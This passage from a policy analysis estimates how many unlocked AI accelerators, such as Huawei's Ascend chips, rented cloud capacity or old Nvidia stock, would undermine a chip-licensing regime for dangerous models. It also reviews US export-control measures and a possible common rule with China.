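Published weights, on the other hand, spread as easily as encryption software did, and only the hardware to run them remains scarce.

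## How many unlocked chips would defeat the purpose?

Eight of Huawei's accelerators can run one copy of a model with a trillion parameters, but a service as large as OpenAI's would need more than a million. The number of unlocked chips that would defeat a licensing regime therefore depends on what the regime is for. It could have any of three aims:

- Stop any determined group from running a dangerous model. This fails if a few chips leak.
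- Make misuse rarer among ordinary users. This fails if many of the people who would misuse a model switch to unlocked chips.
- Prevent very large deployments. This fails if one operator can gather enough chips from outside makers. For the largest deployments, that means more than Huawei ships in a year.

### Chips for one copy

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. A compressed version fits on one Huawei Atlas 800 A3 server or two Atlas 800 A2 servers, according to *Kimi-K2.6*, a setup guide for vLLM Ascend, the plugin that runs models on Huawei's Ascend chips.

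Each A2 server has eight accelerators with 64 GB of memory each. The guide lists the A3 as having 16 devices with 64 GB each, while vLLM Ascend's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* lists eight with 128 GB each. These are probably the same hardware, since a 910C has 128 GB and two processor dies, which software can treat as separate devices. One copy of Kimi K2.6 therefore needs eight chips with 128 GB or 16 with 64 GB.

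Huawei shipped 812,000 accelerators in China in 2025. A thousandth of that is 812 chips, enough for about 50 to 100 copies. DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs twice as many chips, so the same 812 would run 25 to 50 copies of it. The smaller V4-Flash fits on a single server of either type, according to vLLM Ascend's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, so 812 chips would run about 100 copies.

Each copy can serve several people at once. The sample settings for Kimi K2.6 let one A3 server handle 16 requests at a time, and those for V4-Pro let two servers together handle 64. At those settings, 812 of the larger chips could handle roughly 1,600 to 3,200 requests at once. The settings are examples for people installing the models, so the real limits could be higher or lower.

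Memory is one reason a public service needs many more chips than running a single copy of the model does. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) explains that the chips must store a record of every active conversation alongside the weights, so their memory limits how many requests they can serve. For a Kimi K2.6 service that processes prompts and generates answers on separate machines, vLLM Ascend recommends four A3 servers over two because two don't have enough memory for many simultaneous requests.

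### Chips for millions of users

OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It used roughly half of its computing power that year to run models for about a billion users. That is around 870,000 H100-equivalents, or one for every 1,150 users.

The number of chips needed for AI agents is much less certain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compares the number of tokens OpenAI's chips could generate in a day with the number needed to match a day of human work. It estimates that 480,000 H100-equivalents could run about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks AI can already do, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million workers. At the central estimate, 300,000 workers would need about 21,000 H100-equivalents.

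The sample settings in the setup guides imply a higher figure of 75,000 to 150,000 Huawei chips if 300,000 agents all ran at once and each took up one request. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an estimate on the personal website 01.me, puts the number of AI workers worldwide at 6.8 million, slightly fewer than Epoch thought OpenAI alone could run. Such estimates are useful only for orders of magnitude.

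The table converts these amounts into Ascend 910Cs using figures from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Each 910C counts as 0.77 of an H100, and the world total is 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Use | H100-equivalents | Ascend 910Cs | Compared with Huawei's 2025 shipments | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of Kimi K2.6 | 6 | 8 | 0.001% | 0.00003% |
| 100 copies of Kimi K2.6 | 600 | 800 | 0.1% | 0.003% |
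| Chatbot for 10 million people | 8,700 | 11,000 | 1.4% | 0.04% |
| 300,000 agents | 21,000–115,000 | 27,000–150,000 | 3–18% | 0.1–0.6% |
| Service the size of OpenAI's | 870,000 | 1.1 million | 140% | 4.4% |

Serving the 10 million chatbot users would take surprisingly few chips, but a rough check supports the estimate. At OpenAI's ratio, 812 Ascend 910Cs would serve about 700,000 people. Epoch AI estimated that ChatGPT sent around 4 billion messages a day in 2025, or about four per user. At that rate, 700,000 people would need about 33 answers a second. If each answer took a minute to write, about 2,000 would be in progress at any time, which is within the range the sample settings allow. Demand would be higher at busy times of day.

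The table may understate how well the 910C runs models, because H100-equivalents count only arithmetic speed and leave out the chip's memory bandwidth. Huawei's less mature software would reduce that performance, and many of the chips it shipped in 2025 were probably weaker than the 910C.

### Stopping a determined group

To keep every determined group from running Kimi K2.6, a regime would have to prevent each one from getting even eight chips, or 0.001% of Huawei's 2025 shipments.

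Existing export controls fall far short of that standard. ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers have brought about 450,000 H100-equivalents into China, mostly in 2024 and 2025, with a range from under 200,000 to over 1.3 million. Those were American chips that their maker was legally barred from selling there. An outside maker would sell its chips openly, so the regime would have to rely on other countries to stop them at the border.

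The group would also need the weights and someone who could get the software working. If the developer has kept the weights secret, protecting them would do more to stop the group than controlling chips would. Once the weights are public, the group may need only eight chips and a competent engineer.

More chips would mostly make the group faster. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) describes how developers improve a model's results by having it attempt a problem repeatedly or reason for longer. Suppose an attack takes 1,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens each. If one copy handles 16 attempts at a time and writes 20 tokens a second for each, the work takes about three and a half days. A hundred copies could run all the attempts at once and finish in about an hour and a half. Limiting a group to one copy would matter if its target could detect and stop the attack within a day, but not if the group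 could spend days looking for a software flaw.

### Making misuse rarer

For ordinary users, the total share who switch to unlocked chips is a poor measure of the control's failure. Suppose a country has a million users, 1,000 of whom would misuse a model if they could, and 20,000 users (2 per cent) switch. If 50 of the 1,000 would-be misusers switch, the control could still prevent up to 95 per cent of the misuse. If 600 of them switch, it could prevent at most 40 per cent.

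The second case seems more realistic, because people who want a blocked use have the most reason to switch. If harmless hobbyists switched to avoid a broad control, the outside makers' share would rise without adding much misuse.

Chip supply would do little to limit this kind of switching. Huawei could serve 10 million chatbot users with less than 2 per cent of what it shipped in 2025. Whether ordinary users switched would depend more on whether they wanted an unrestricted service and how easily they could find one.

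### Preventing very large deployments

Chinese companies have designed and sold accelerators equivalent to about 900,000 H100s in total, according to ChinaTalk. That is close to what OpenAI used to run its models at the end of 2025. An operator would need nearly all of those accelerators, or all the Ascend chips that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, to build a service that large. Other Chinese companies are already using or waiting for those chips, so only the Chinese government could plausibly divert them all to one project.

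Even a smaller deployment could serve tens of millions of people. DeepSeek's planned data centre of 160,000 Ascend 950DTs would have the computing power of about 80,000 H100s, since each chip is equivalent to about half an H100. At OpenAI's ratio of users to computing power, that could serve around 90 million people with only 0.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

If a regime aimed to stop anyone from building a larger AI workforce than its member countries have, outside chipmakers would be a minor problem for now. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share was falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and those rented abroad. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent, so a regime that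 bound them would cover most of the capacity for very large deployments.

If the danger is 300,000 agents breaking into computer networks, relative size matters much less. The agents would need at most a few tenths of a per cent of the world's computing power. Doubling American computing power would not weaken them, though it might help the defenders.

Large deployments are at least easier to detect because they draw more power. DeepSeek's data centre would draw nearly 300 megawatts, at about 1.8 kilowatts for each 950DT and its share of the server. A single server with eight of the same chips draws at most 14.5 kilowatts, about as much as two home car chargers.

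### Renting an unlocked chip

A user who can rent unlocked chips doesn't need to import or own any. Kimi K2.6 runs on eight of Nvidia's H200s, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*. In August 2025 an H200 cost about $1.60 an hour, according to a SemiAnalysis survey cited in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Eight would have cost $12.80 an hour, or about $500 for a 40-hour week.

That price appears to be for three-year contracts. Short rentals cost more, and the shortage of accelerators has probably raised prices since. But even at five times the price, renting for a week would cost about $2,600, compared with nearly $300,000 to buy eight of Huawei's 950DT cards. Huawei's rental prices may differ from Nvidia's, but they would have to be extremely high to make buying cheaper for a short project.

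Huawei Cloud has offered Ascend 950 computing overseas since the end of November 2026. It also publishes technical help for customers who want to run open-weight models. For example, its *Minimum Number of PUs and Maximum Sequence Length Supported by Each Model* lists Qwen3-14B as needing one processor with 64 GB of memory. Customers run these models through vLLM, which can also load modified weights.

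It is unclear what identity checks Huawei makes on foreign customers or whether it refuses to run particular models. A Chinese cloud company might block a model that Beijing considered dangerous, since a model that helps people build weapons threatens China too. It would have less reason to block one that Washington had withheld to protect an American lead.

Identity checks are also harder for inference than for training. Ansari notes that a company training a large model is usually an identifiable customer with a long contract, whereas inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by programs. Someone renting eight chips for a week would look like thousands of other customers. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, but the rule had not taken effect when ChinaTalk made its estimate.

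Renting chips across borders already happens on a large scale, mostly by Chinese companies using chips abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that they had remote access to about a million H100-equivalents, more than all the accelerators China had designed for itself. The estimate ranges from 600,000 to 1.8 million because only the cloud companies know who their customers are. US rules of November 2026 restrict this access, which had let Chinese companies use chips they could not legally import. Foreigners could use Chinese clouds to reach unlocked chips in the same way.

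A small rental business could therefore undo much of a control on ordinary misuse. If a Chinese cloud company set aside 5,000 Ascend 910Cs for foreign customers, it could serve about 4 million people at OpenAI's ratio of users to chips. Those 5,000 chips are 0.6 per cent of Huawei's 2025 shipments.

Renting has drawbacks for someone with something to hide. The customer needs an account and a way to pay, and the company that owns the chips may be able to see what runs on them. A criminal might use a stolen identity. A foreign government's hackers would probably prefer their own servers to rented ones in China.

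### Old chips and new supply

For years after a regime began, a group could evade the control with an old Nvidia chip, so Huawei's refusal to take part might seem to matter little in that period.

Old accelerators remain useful for inference much longer than for training frontier models. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites an Epoch estimate that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. By the paper's own estimate, chips with built-in controls would displace other chips from frontier work 3.7 to 7.9 years after their maker starts developing them. But AMD's MI250, a 2021 chip, was running DeepSeek's V4-Flash in 2026.

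A simple model gives a rough estimate of how long the old chips would dominate. Suppose every maker except Huawei had switched to locked chips at the start of 2026, when the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents. Suppose also that Huawei makes 880,000 H100-equivalents a year and that owners retire a fifth of all unlocked chips each year.

| Years after the switch | Old unlocked chips in use (H100-equivalents) | Huawei's newer chips in use (H100-equivalents) |
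|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 million | 0 |
| 5 | 6.6 million | 3.0 million |
| 10 | 2.1 million | 3.9 million |
| 15 | 0.7 million | 4.2 million |

Huawei's newer chips would overtake the old ones after nearly eight years. They would level off at about 4.4 million, while the stock of old chips would keep shrinking. If Huawei increased its output as planned, its chips would overtake the old ones sooner.

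O'Gara and colleagues warn that the longer controls take to arrive, the more chips there will be without them. Nvidia's production in 2026 alone should roughly double the world's stock, so a regime that started a year later would begin with about 40 million unlocked H100-equivalents. Huawei's newer chips would then take more than ten years to overtake them.

The old chips weaken the objection about outside chipmakers most when the aim is to stop determined groups. In the model, the 2.1 million old chips left after ten years could still run well over 100,000 copies of Kimi K2.6. Huawei's chips would add to a supply that was already far too large to control.

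Huawei would matter much sooner for very large deployments. Most of the old chips belong to a few American companies, which are unlikely to hand 100,000 of them to someone who wants to run a forbidden model. As those companies sell the chips off, scattered buyers would get hardware that was several years old and out of warranty. Huawei could supply 100,000 new chips to one customer, along with spare parts and engineering support.

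*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that a regime doesn't need to cover every chip as long as it governs new production. It compares this to the phase-outs of leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals, which set stricter standards for new products and allowed years for the transition. The comparison fits a regime meant to limit the uncontrolled share of computing power. That share would fall even if Huawei stayed out, provided makers of locked chips grew faster than Huawei. But running a copy of a model takes a fixed number of chips, and Huawei would keep that many unlocked chips available indefinitely.

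### What delay could buy

An imperfect control can still make misuse slower and more expensive. Gomes compares hardware controls to door locks, which are worth having even though they don't stop every burglar.

Suppose 100 criminal groups would each use a new model for two attacks a month. If the control delays 60 of them by six months, it prevents up to 720 attacks in that time, even if every group eventually gets the model. Some of those attacks would still happen later unless software companies used the six months to find and fix the flaws that the groups would have exploited.

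How much delay the control causes would vary a great deal:

- **A person without technical skills** might never manage to run the model, unless somebody offered it as a website or an app on unlocked chips.
- **A small group with money and an engineer** could probably rent chips within days. Buying and setting up its own server might take weeks or months.
- **A foreign company that wants thousands of chips** could wait a year or more. An Ascend takes about eight months to make, and Chinese customers are already competing for them.
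- **A Chinese company or government agency** would face no new delay, because it could keep using the chips it already buys.

The delay would also shrink as models become more efficient. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 became more than 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell by only about 30 per cent a year, which accounts for a factor of about two. Smaller models, better software and competition must explain most of the rest. If the number of chips needed for a given ability halved every year, then three years from now a single accelerator could run a model as capable as one that needs eight today.

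A leaky control could also do harm. Gomes argues that restrictions push people from auditable services to foreign providers and private hardware, which nobody can audit. An American cloud company might notice a customer asking for help with a cyberattack and close the account, but it couldn't if the customer had moved to a server in another country.

His evidence for this shift is indirect and includes chip smuggling and a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Neither shows how many people would leave a monitored service because of a lock on its chips. Probably few would leave if the control were narrow.

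## What can governments do about makers that stay outside?

A licensing regime led by the United States could bind most chipmakers outside China, because nearly all of them rely on American technology and on a few foundries in allied countries. It could not force Huawei to install execution controls. Governments could still limit Huawei's production, keep its chips out of other markets, offer buyers better chips that include controls, or try to agree on a common rule with Beijing. Some of these measures conflict. For example, restricting Chinese chipmaking makes an agreement with China harder to reach.

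### Compelling makers that use American technology

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control some goods that foreign companies make abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, sets out the test for AI chips in *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*. A foreign-made chip above a certain performance can fall under American law if it is the direct product of controlled American software or technology, or if it comes from a factory where an essential piece of equipment is the product of American technology. Whether the rule applies also depends on where the chip is going.

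The United States could forbid foundries to make powerful accelerators that lack an execution control. Rebellions, a South Korean start-up, would find such a rule hard to escape. Chip designers nearly everywhere use software from American companies such as Synopsys and Cadence, and Rebellions has its chips made by TSMC or Samsung, whose factories contain American machines. A foundry that disobeyed could lose its supply of American tools and spare parts, so it would probably refuse to make the chips. Axelera AI in the Netherlands and Hailo in Israel are in the same position, at least for any chips powerful enough to fall under the rule.

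The existing rule would need a worldwide scope to control chips sold in Seoul or Amsterdam, since an older version of its paragraph on AI chips covered those bound for China or Macau. The bureau has written separate versions of the rule for Russia and Belarus, Iran, supercomputers and blacklisted companies. Adding one for unlocked chips would follow that pattern, but it would affect many more friendly countries.

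American law also formally covers chips that a Chinese company designs and makes at home. SMIC's factories still use foreign equipment, and the bureau presumes that advanced Chinese chips involved American software or tools. But an American order would carry less weight with Huawei and SMIC than with Samsung, which would obey because it has a great deal to lose. The United States has restricted sales to Huawei since 2019 and to SMIC since 2020, so it has already imposed much of the punishment it could threaten. Chinese officials would not enforce the order on its behalf. The legal claim will also weaken if SMIC replaces its American machines with Chinese ones.

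Huawei got around the rule by ordering from TSMC through shell companies. A requirement to install execution controls might be harder to evade this way, because it would apply to the chip no matter who ordered it, so the foundry would not have to identify the real customer. But the foundry would have to know whether the finished product enforced the control, and it makes the silicon, not the firmware. Someone would also need to inspect completed accelerators.

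The rule's main drawback is political. In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Vipra argues that it would let one government decide what the rest of the world may do with advanced chips. China had already brought a World Trade Organization dispute over the chip export controls that use the same rule. Vipra also points to RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions that processors follow, which India, China and the European Union have supported partly to rely less on licensed designs. Designers who use an open standard still depend on TSMC to make their chips, so the rule would still bind most start-ups for now.

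### Limiting what Chinese factories can make

If the United States can't make Huawei install a control, it can try to limit how many chips Huawei makes by restricting chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's tightest constraint. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted both in December 2024.

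The most important chipmaking machines come from American allies. SMIC makes its most advanced chips with deep ultraviolet immersion scanners, which print circuit patterns onto silicon and come from the Dutch company ASML. China has no domestic equivalent for volume production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. American toolmakers may not service equipment in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains.

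The MATCH Act is meant to close that gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would require licences to send the most important chipmaking tools anywhere in China and set a policy of refusing those licences. The only exception is for existing foreign-owned factories. The tools include immersion scanners and equipment for making through-silicon vias, the vertical connections between layers of stacked memory, so the bill would restrict the production of HBM as well as processors. It would also cut off factories linked to SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker CXMT, among others.

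The bill gives American officials a period to persuade allied governments to adopt the same controls. If any refuses, the United States must impose the controls itself through the foreign direct product rule. The bill claims authority over foreign equipment that contains any amount of controlled American content.

The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which went before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April, loosened several of these terms:

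| Provision | Bill as introduced | Committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to adopt matching controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Treatment of licence applications for restricted factories | refusal | presumption of refusal |
| Servicing of tools in restricted factories | licence needed, with a policy of refusal | licence needed |
| Life of the act | five years | five years |

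The committee approved an amended version of the substitute by 36 votes to 8, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. In early December 2026 the act was awaiting a vote as part of the annual defence bill, packaged with the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. Eastland reports that foreign toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban.

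That change matters because limits on servicing are the part of the act that could reduce output from existing factories. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff at their customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace parts. Some experts cited in ChinaTalk's article think China's advanced tools would stop working within a year without this support. Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein thought the original bill could freeze China's advanced chipmaking capacity at its current level, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*.

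ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop. Most of the engineers who maintain these machines in China are Chinese, and Chinese chipmakers could hire them if their employers had to leave. Parts would be a bigger problem. An immersion scanner needs a new laser from time to time, usually from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. China's Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply one instead, and unauthorized suppliers already copy many other parts. The effect on existing production is therefore uncertain, but the effect on expansion should be larger, because SMIC can't replace a whole ASML scanner with a Chinese one.

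Allied companies would bear much of the cost. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and servicing machines there can bring in up to a quarter of a toolmaker's income. The waiting period in the committee's version, up to 300 days with the extension, would also give Chinese factories time to stockpile machines.

Even a restriction on production that cut Huawei's 2025 shipments by 90 per cent would have left about 81,000 accelerators. At eight chips a copy, they could run about 10,000 copies of a model with a trillion parameters. Such limits would do little to stop a small group that needed only one server.

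### The AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act covers exports of American chips to China, so it does not reduce Huawei's output. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) describes the original House bill as an attempt to give Congress the kind of review it has over major arms sales. The Commerce Department would notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block a licence by joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

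The tougher version in the December package would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. It also aims to prevent Chinese AI companies from using such chips remotely in foreign data centres. The White House added provisions on those data centres, but the Trump administration had not endorsed the three bills in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

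The MATCH Act would make Huawei's chips harder to produce, while the AI Overwatch Act would leave Chinese companies with fewer alternatives to them. In the short term, the two acts together might help a licensing regime outside China, because Huawei already can't meet Chinese demand and would have even fewer chips to export. In the longer term, guaranteed customers and high prices would help Huawei and its suppliers pay for new factories.

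### Do restrictions speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics of export controls think the controls eventually increase the supply of outside chips. Vipra argues that if AI is valuable enough for the United States to deny China the hardware, it is also valuable enough for China to spend enormous sums making its own. On this view, each new restriction brings Chinese chipmakers more state money and more customers who can't buy from abroad. The MATCH Act could help Chinese toolmakers in the same way. Chinese tools for etching silicon and depositing thin layers on it are already at or near the standard that advanced chips need, according to ChinaTalk, so a factory that lost its Japanese supplier would have good reason to try them.

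Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that developers adapt to having fewer chips. DeepSeek produced a competitive model partly by managing memory more efficiently, which also makes models easier to run on Huawei's hardware. The article accepts that export controls have still limited the computing power available to Chinese companies.

Defenders of export controls reply that China wanted self-sufficiency anyway. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year, long before the United States imposed broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. More recently, Beijing kept out most of the H200 chips that the Trump administration was willing to sell, so it is unlikely to abandon its own chip industry if restrictions end.

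Supporters of the restrictions also think they hold output down in the meantime. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations supports the MATCH Act as a way to protect the lead in advanced chipmaking and says China has widely exploited gaps in the present controls. In Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, Gregory Allen of CSIS argues that sales to China would have come at the expense of other customers, because Nvidia could already sell every chip that TSMC made for it. If he is right, the controls have cost American companies less revenue than the lost Chinese orders suggest.

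Both sides could be right, over different periods. Suppose that without restrictions on tools and memory, Chinese makers would produce the equivalent of 4 million H100s this year and increase output by 40 per cent a year. Suppose that with the restrictions they produce 1 million but grow by 70 per cent a year, because the government invests more. Restricted production would overtake unrestricted production after about seven years. If the restrictions raised growth only to 50 per cent, it would take about 20 years. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows how fast production would grow without the controls. Huawei's shipments nearly doubled between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, but the controls could have either sped up that growth by prompting new investment or slowed it.

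The critics have a stronger case against banning chip sales than against restricting tools and memory. A sales ban creates demand for Huawei's chips without making them harder to produce. For now, though, Huawei can't get enough memory to supply its existing customers, so more demand mostly raises prices. That favours the ban's defenders for the next few years. Their case will weaken if CXMT learns to make HBM in volume, because Huawei could then make more chips to meet the extra demand.

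If the restrictions do delay Chinese production by several years, their value to a licensing regime depends on how governments use that time. Execution controls are still only a proposal, so the delay could end before most of the world's accelerators have them.

### Keeping unlocked chips out of other markets

Participating governments could ban the sale and use of unlocked chips within their borders. The nearest existing measure is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), which warns companies that using advanced Chinese AI chips, even abroad, may break American law.

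A Chinese designer probably needed an American licence to send its design files to the foundry, because the chip involved American technology. The foundry probably needed another to send back the finished chips. If nobody obtained those licences, the transfers violated American export rules. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone who knows of the violation to buy, use, transport, finance or service the chips. The bureau's published presumption makes it harder for a buyer to claim ignorance.

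The guidance names Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. Penalties can include prison, fines and loss of access to American exports. The only exception is for people who obtain a chip solely to analyse it. The law firm Freshfields reads the guidance as effectively requiring a licence for any use of these chips.

Huawei's newer Ascend 950s are not on the list, but the guidance covers any Chinese chip in export class 3A090. A chip falls in that class if its speed in teraflops, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, reaches 4,800, although some smaller, denser chips qualify at 1,600. The 950PR in Huawei's Atlas 350 card scores 425 × 16, or 6,800. Moore Threads' S80 gaming card scores about 460. A market ban based on the same class would therefore cover Huawei's main accelerators but still let private buyers import cheap gaming cards.

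Other governments have not always gone along with the American guidance. China's commerce ministry said in May 2025 that anyone who helped carry it out might be breaking Chinese law. A multinational company could therefore face penalties from one government for using Ascend chips and from the other for refusing them. In Malaysia, a deputy minister announced a national AI project with Ascend chips within a week of the guidance, and her office withdrew the remarks a day later. But the Malaysian government was seriously considering Ascend 910Cs again in September 2026, so the guidance may have delayed a purchase without ruling it out.

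A ban would work best against data centres. A large installation needs a building, a power connection and a supply of parts, and its owner usually has other business with American companies. A ban would be much harder to enforce against private buyers and small criminal groups, who could also rent chips from Huawei Cloud without importing anything.

The US rules of November 2026 restrict rental in the opposite direction by requiring licences for some chips that serve Chinese companies from foreign data centres. Kasanmascheff reports that the House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department license remote access to controlled equipment. Both measures depend on American authority over the chips or the data centre's owner. To stop a customer in Europe from renting an Ascend chip in China, European governments would have to regulate the customer, the payment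 or the internet connection.

A ban would most hurt countries that have trouble getting American chips. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. Countries without enough computing power would have little reason to join the regime if they could buy neither Nvidia's chips nor Huawei's.

### Making locked chips the better purchase

Governments could instead offer access to American chips as a reward. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes easier export terms for chips with security features. Chipmakers could still sell chips without these features, but in smaller quantities.

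When Burga wrote, an American rule sorted countries into three tiers. A company in a middle-tier country could import the equivalent of 1,700 Nvidia H100s a year without a licence. Burga proposed cutting that limit to 200 in countries where smuggling was a concern, but keeping it at 1,700 for chips with a new "High Security" certificate.

To earn the certificate, a chip would have to resist tampering. It would also need either a way to verify that nobody had moved it to a forbidden country or a limit that made it much less useful for forbidden work, such as a revocable operating licence. Location checks could qualify 60 days after the rule appeared, and limits on use after 10 months. The proposal mentions large-scale inference as one kind of misuse that a certified chip might restrict. It does not require chips to check which model they run, but a government could add that requirement once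 the technology existed.

Burga values 1,700 chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. A foreign cloud company that refused certified chips could import only 200, worth $5 million, and would have to find another $37.5 million worth of computing power elsewhere. Huawei could offer few accelerators, and they would be slower, so many companies would probably accept the lock.

The policy would affect Nvidia and AMD directly, but Huawei only by taking away possible customers. It would also leave a gap, because the 200 ordinary chips would still let each company run about 12 to 25 copies of a trillion-parameter model, at 8 to 16 H100s a copy. The limit was meant to stop large-scale smuggling. Stopping even one copy of a dangerous model would require a limit of almost zero, which would amount to a ban on unlocked exports.

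No government has tried making chip exports conditional on an execution control, so the evidence comes from milder conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security has made one kind of authorization for foreign data centres depend on showing that chips have stayed in the right country. In 2016 it exempted sensitive data from some export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard, which the major American cloud providers now offer services to meet. But customers had their own reasons to want encryption, and they would gain nothing directly from a chip that blocked some of their models.

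Burga would rather set conditions than impose a requirement on every exported chip, because many of the mechanisms still need years of research. If a certified mechanism proved easy to break, the bureau could revoke the certificate but could not recall the chips.

Changes in American policy have weakened the offer. President Trump scrapped the three-tier rule in May 2025, so most of these buyers no longer face the restriction that a locked chip was supposed to relax. Chatham House argues that repeated American reversals make it hard for allies to plan. A foreign company is less likely to accept a lock in return for better access if it thinks the next administration might withdraw the access or offer it to everyone.

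Burga would not extend the offer to China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat the controls. The AI Overwatch Act would also bar Blackwell chips from China, locked or unlocked, and China would be unlikely to accept the offer after the H20 dispute.

### A common rule with China

Of these responses, only an agreement with China could put controls into Huawei's chips. It could cover almost the whole industry, because the five makers that dominate the world's AI computing capacity are all American or Chinese.

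Chinese officials have consistently opposed American control over chips. Vipra notes that China called the export restrictions "unilateral bullying". In July 2026 Beijing attacked the three chip bills as a danger to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The internet regulator's questions about the H20 and the remarks by Huawei's Eric Xu fit the same pattern.

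These objections concern rules that Washington would control, so they do not show how Beijing would respond to a reciprocal rule. Chinese positions on the danger from AI itself have sometimes been close to Western ones. In November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models. In March 2024, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao joined Western researchers in a statement that proposed prohibiting AI systems from improving or copying themselves without human approval and from helping people build weapons of mass destruction. Neither document commits China to controls on chips.

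The two governments announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, so they have a forum where they can raise the subject. It would probably be easiest to start with a short list of models that threaten both countries, such as models that give detailed help with biological weapons.

The United States and China could both promise to reject certain models while each controls approvals for its own chips. American chips could accept approvals signed by an American regulator, and Chinese chips could accept approvals signed by a Chinese one. China would then avoid depending on a foreign licence. But each government would have to trust the other not to approve a forbidden model for its own army or intelligence services.

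Vipra thinks that, because of this problem, hardware controls cannot create trust between rivals. Even if every known chip carried a control, China could not rule out that the United States was also making chips without one, or building in a secret way to monitor them. The United States would have the same doubt about Chinese factories. Vipra therefore argues that governments must build trust before they can reach an agreement.

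Inspections could reduce the doubt. Gomes proposes an international body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, supported by chips that can prove what they are running. Inspectors could also compare a factory's output with its memory supplies, much as Epoch AI did for Huawei, but with access to company records. They might notice if 100,000 accelerators were missing, but would be unlikely to notice if only eight were.

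A common rule would also have drawbacks for ordinary users. Vipra warns that governments tend to extend a power beyond its original purpose. If every chip sold in China or the United States could block a model, either government might block models that were politically inconvenient but not dangerous.

Restrictions on Chinese chipmaking complicate any negotiation. Washington can offer relief from them, which would be worth a great deal to SMIC and Huawei, but they also give Beijing more reason to see an American proposal for safety controls as another way to hold China back. The MATCH Act would make the offer harder to deliver, because a president could no longer lift the restrictions without Congress. The committee's text lets officials drop a control on an ally's exports once the ally adopts its own version, but it has no similar provision for lifting the restrictions if China agrees to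 put execution controls in its chips.
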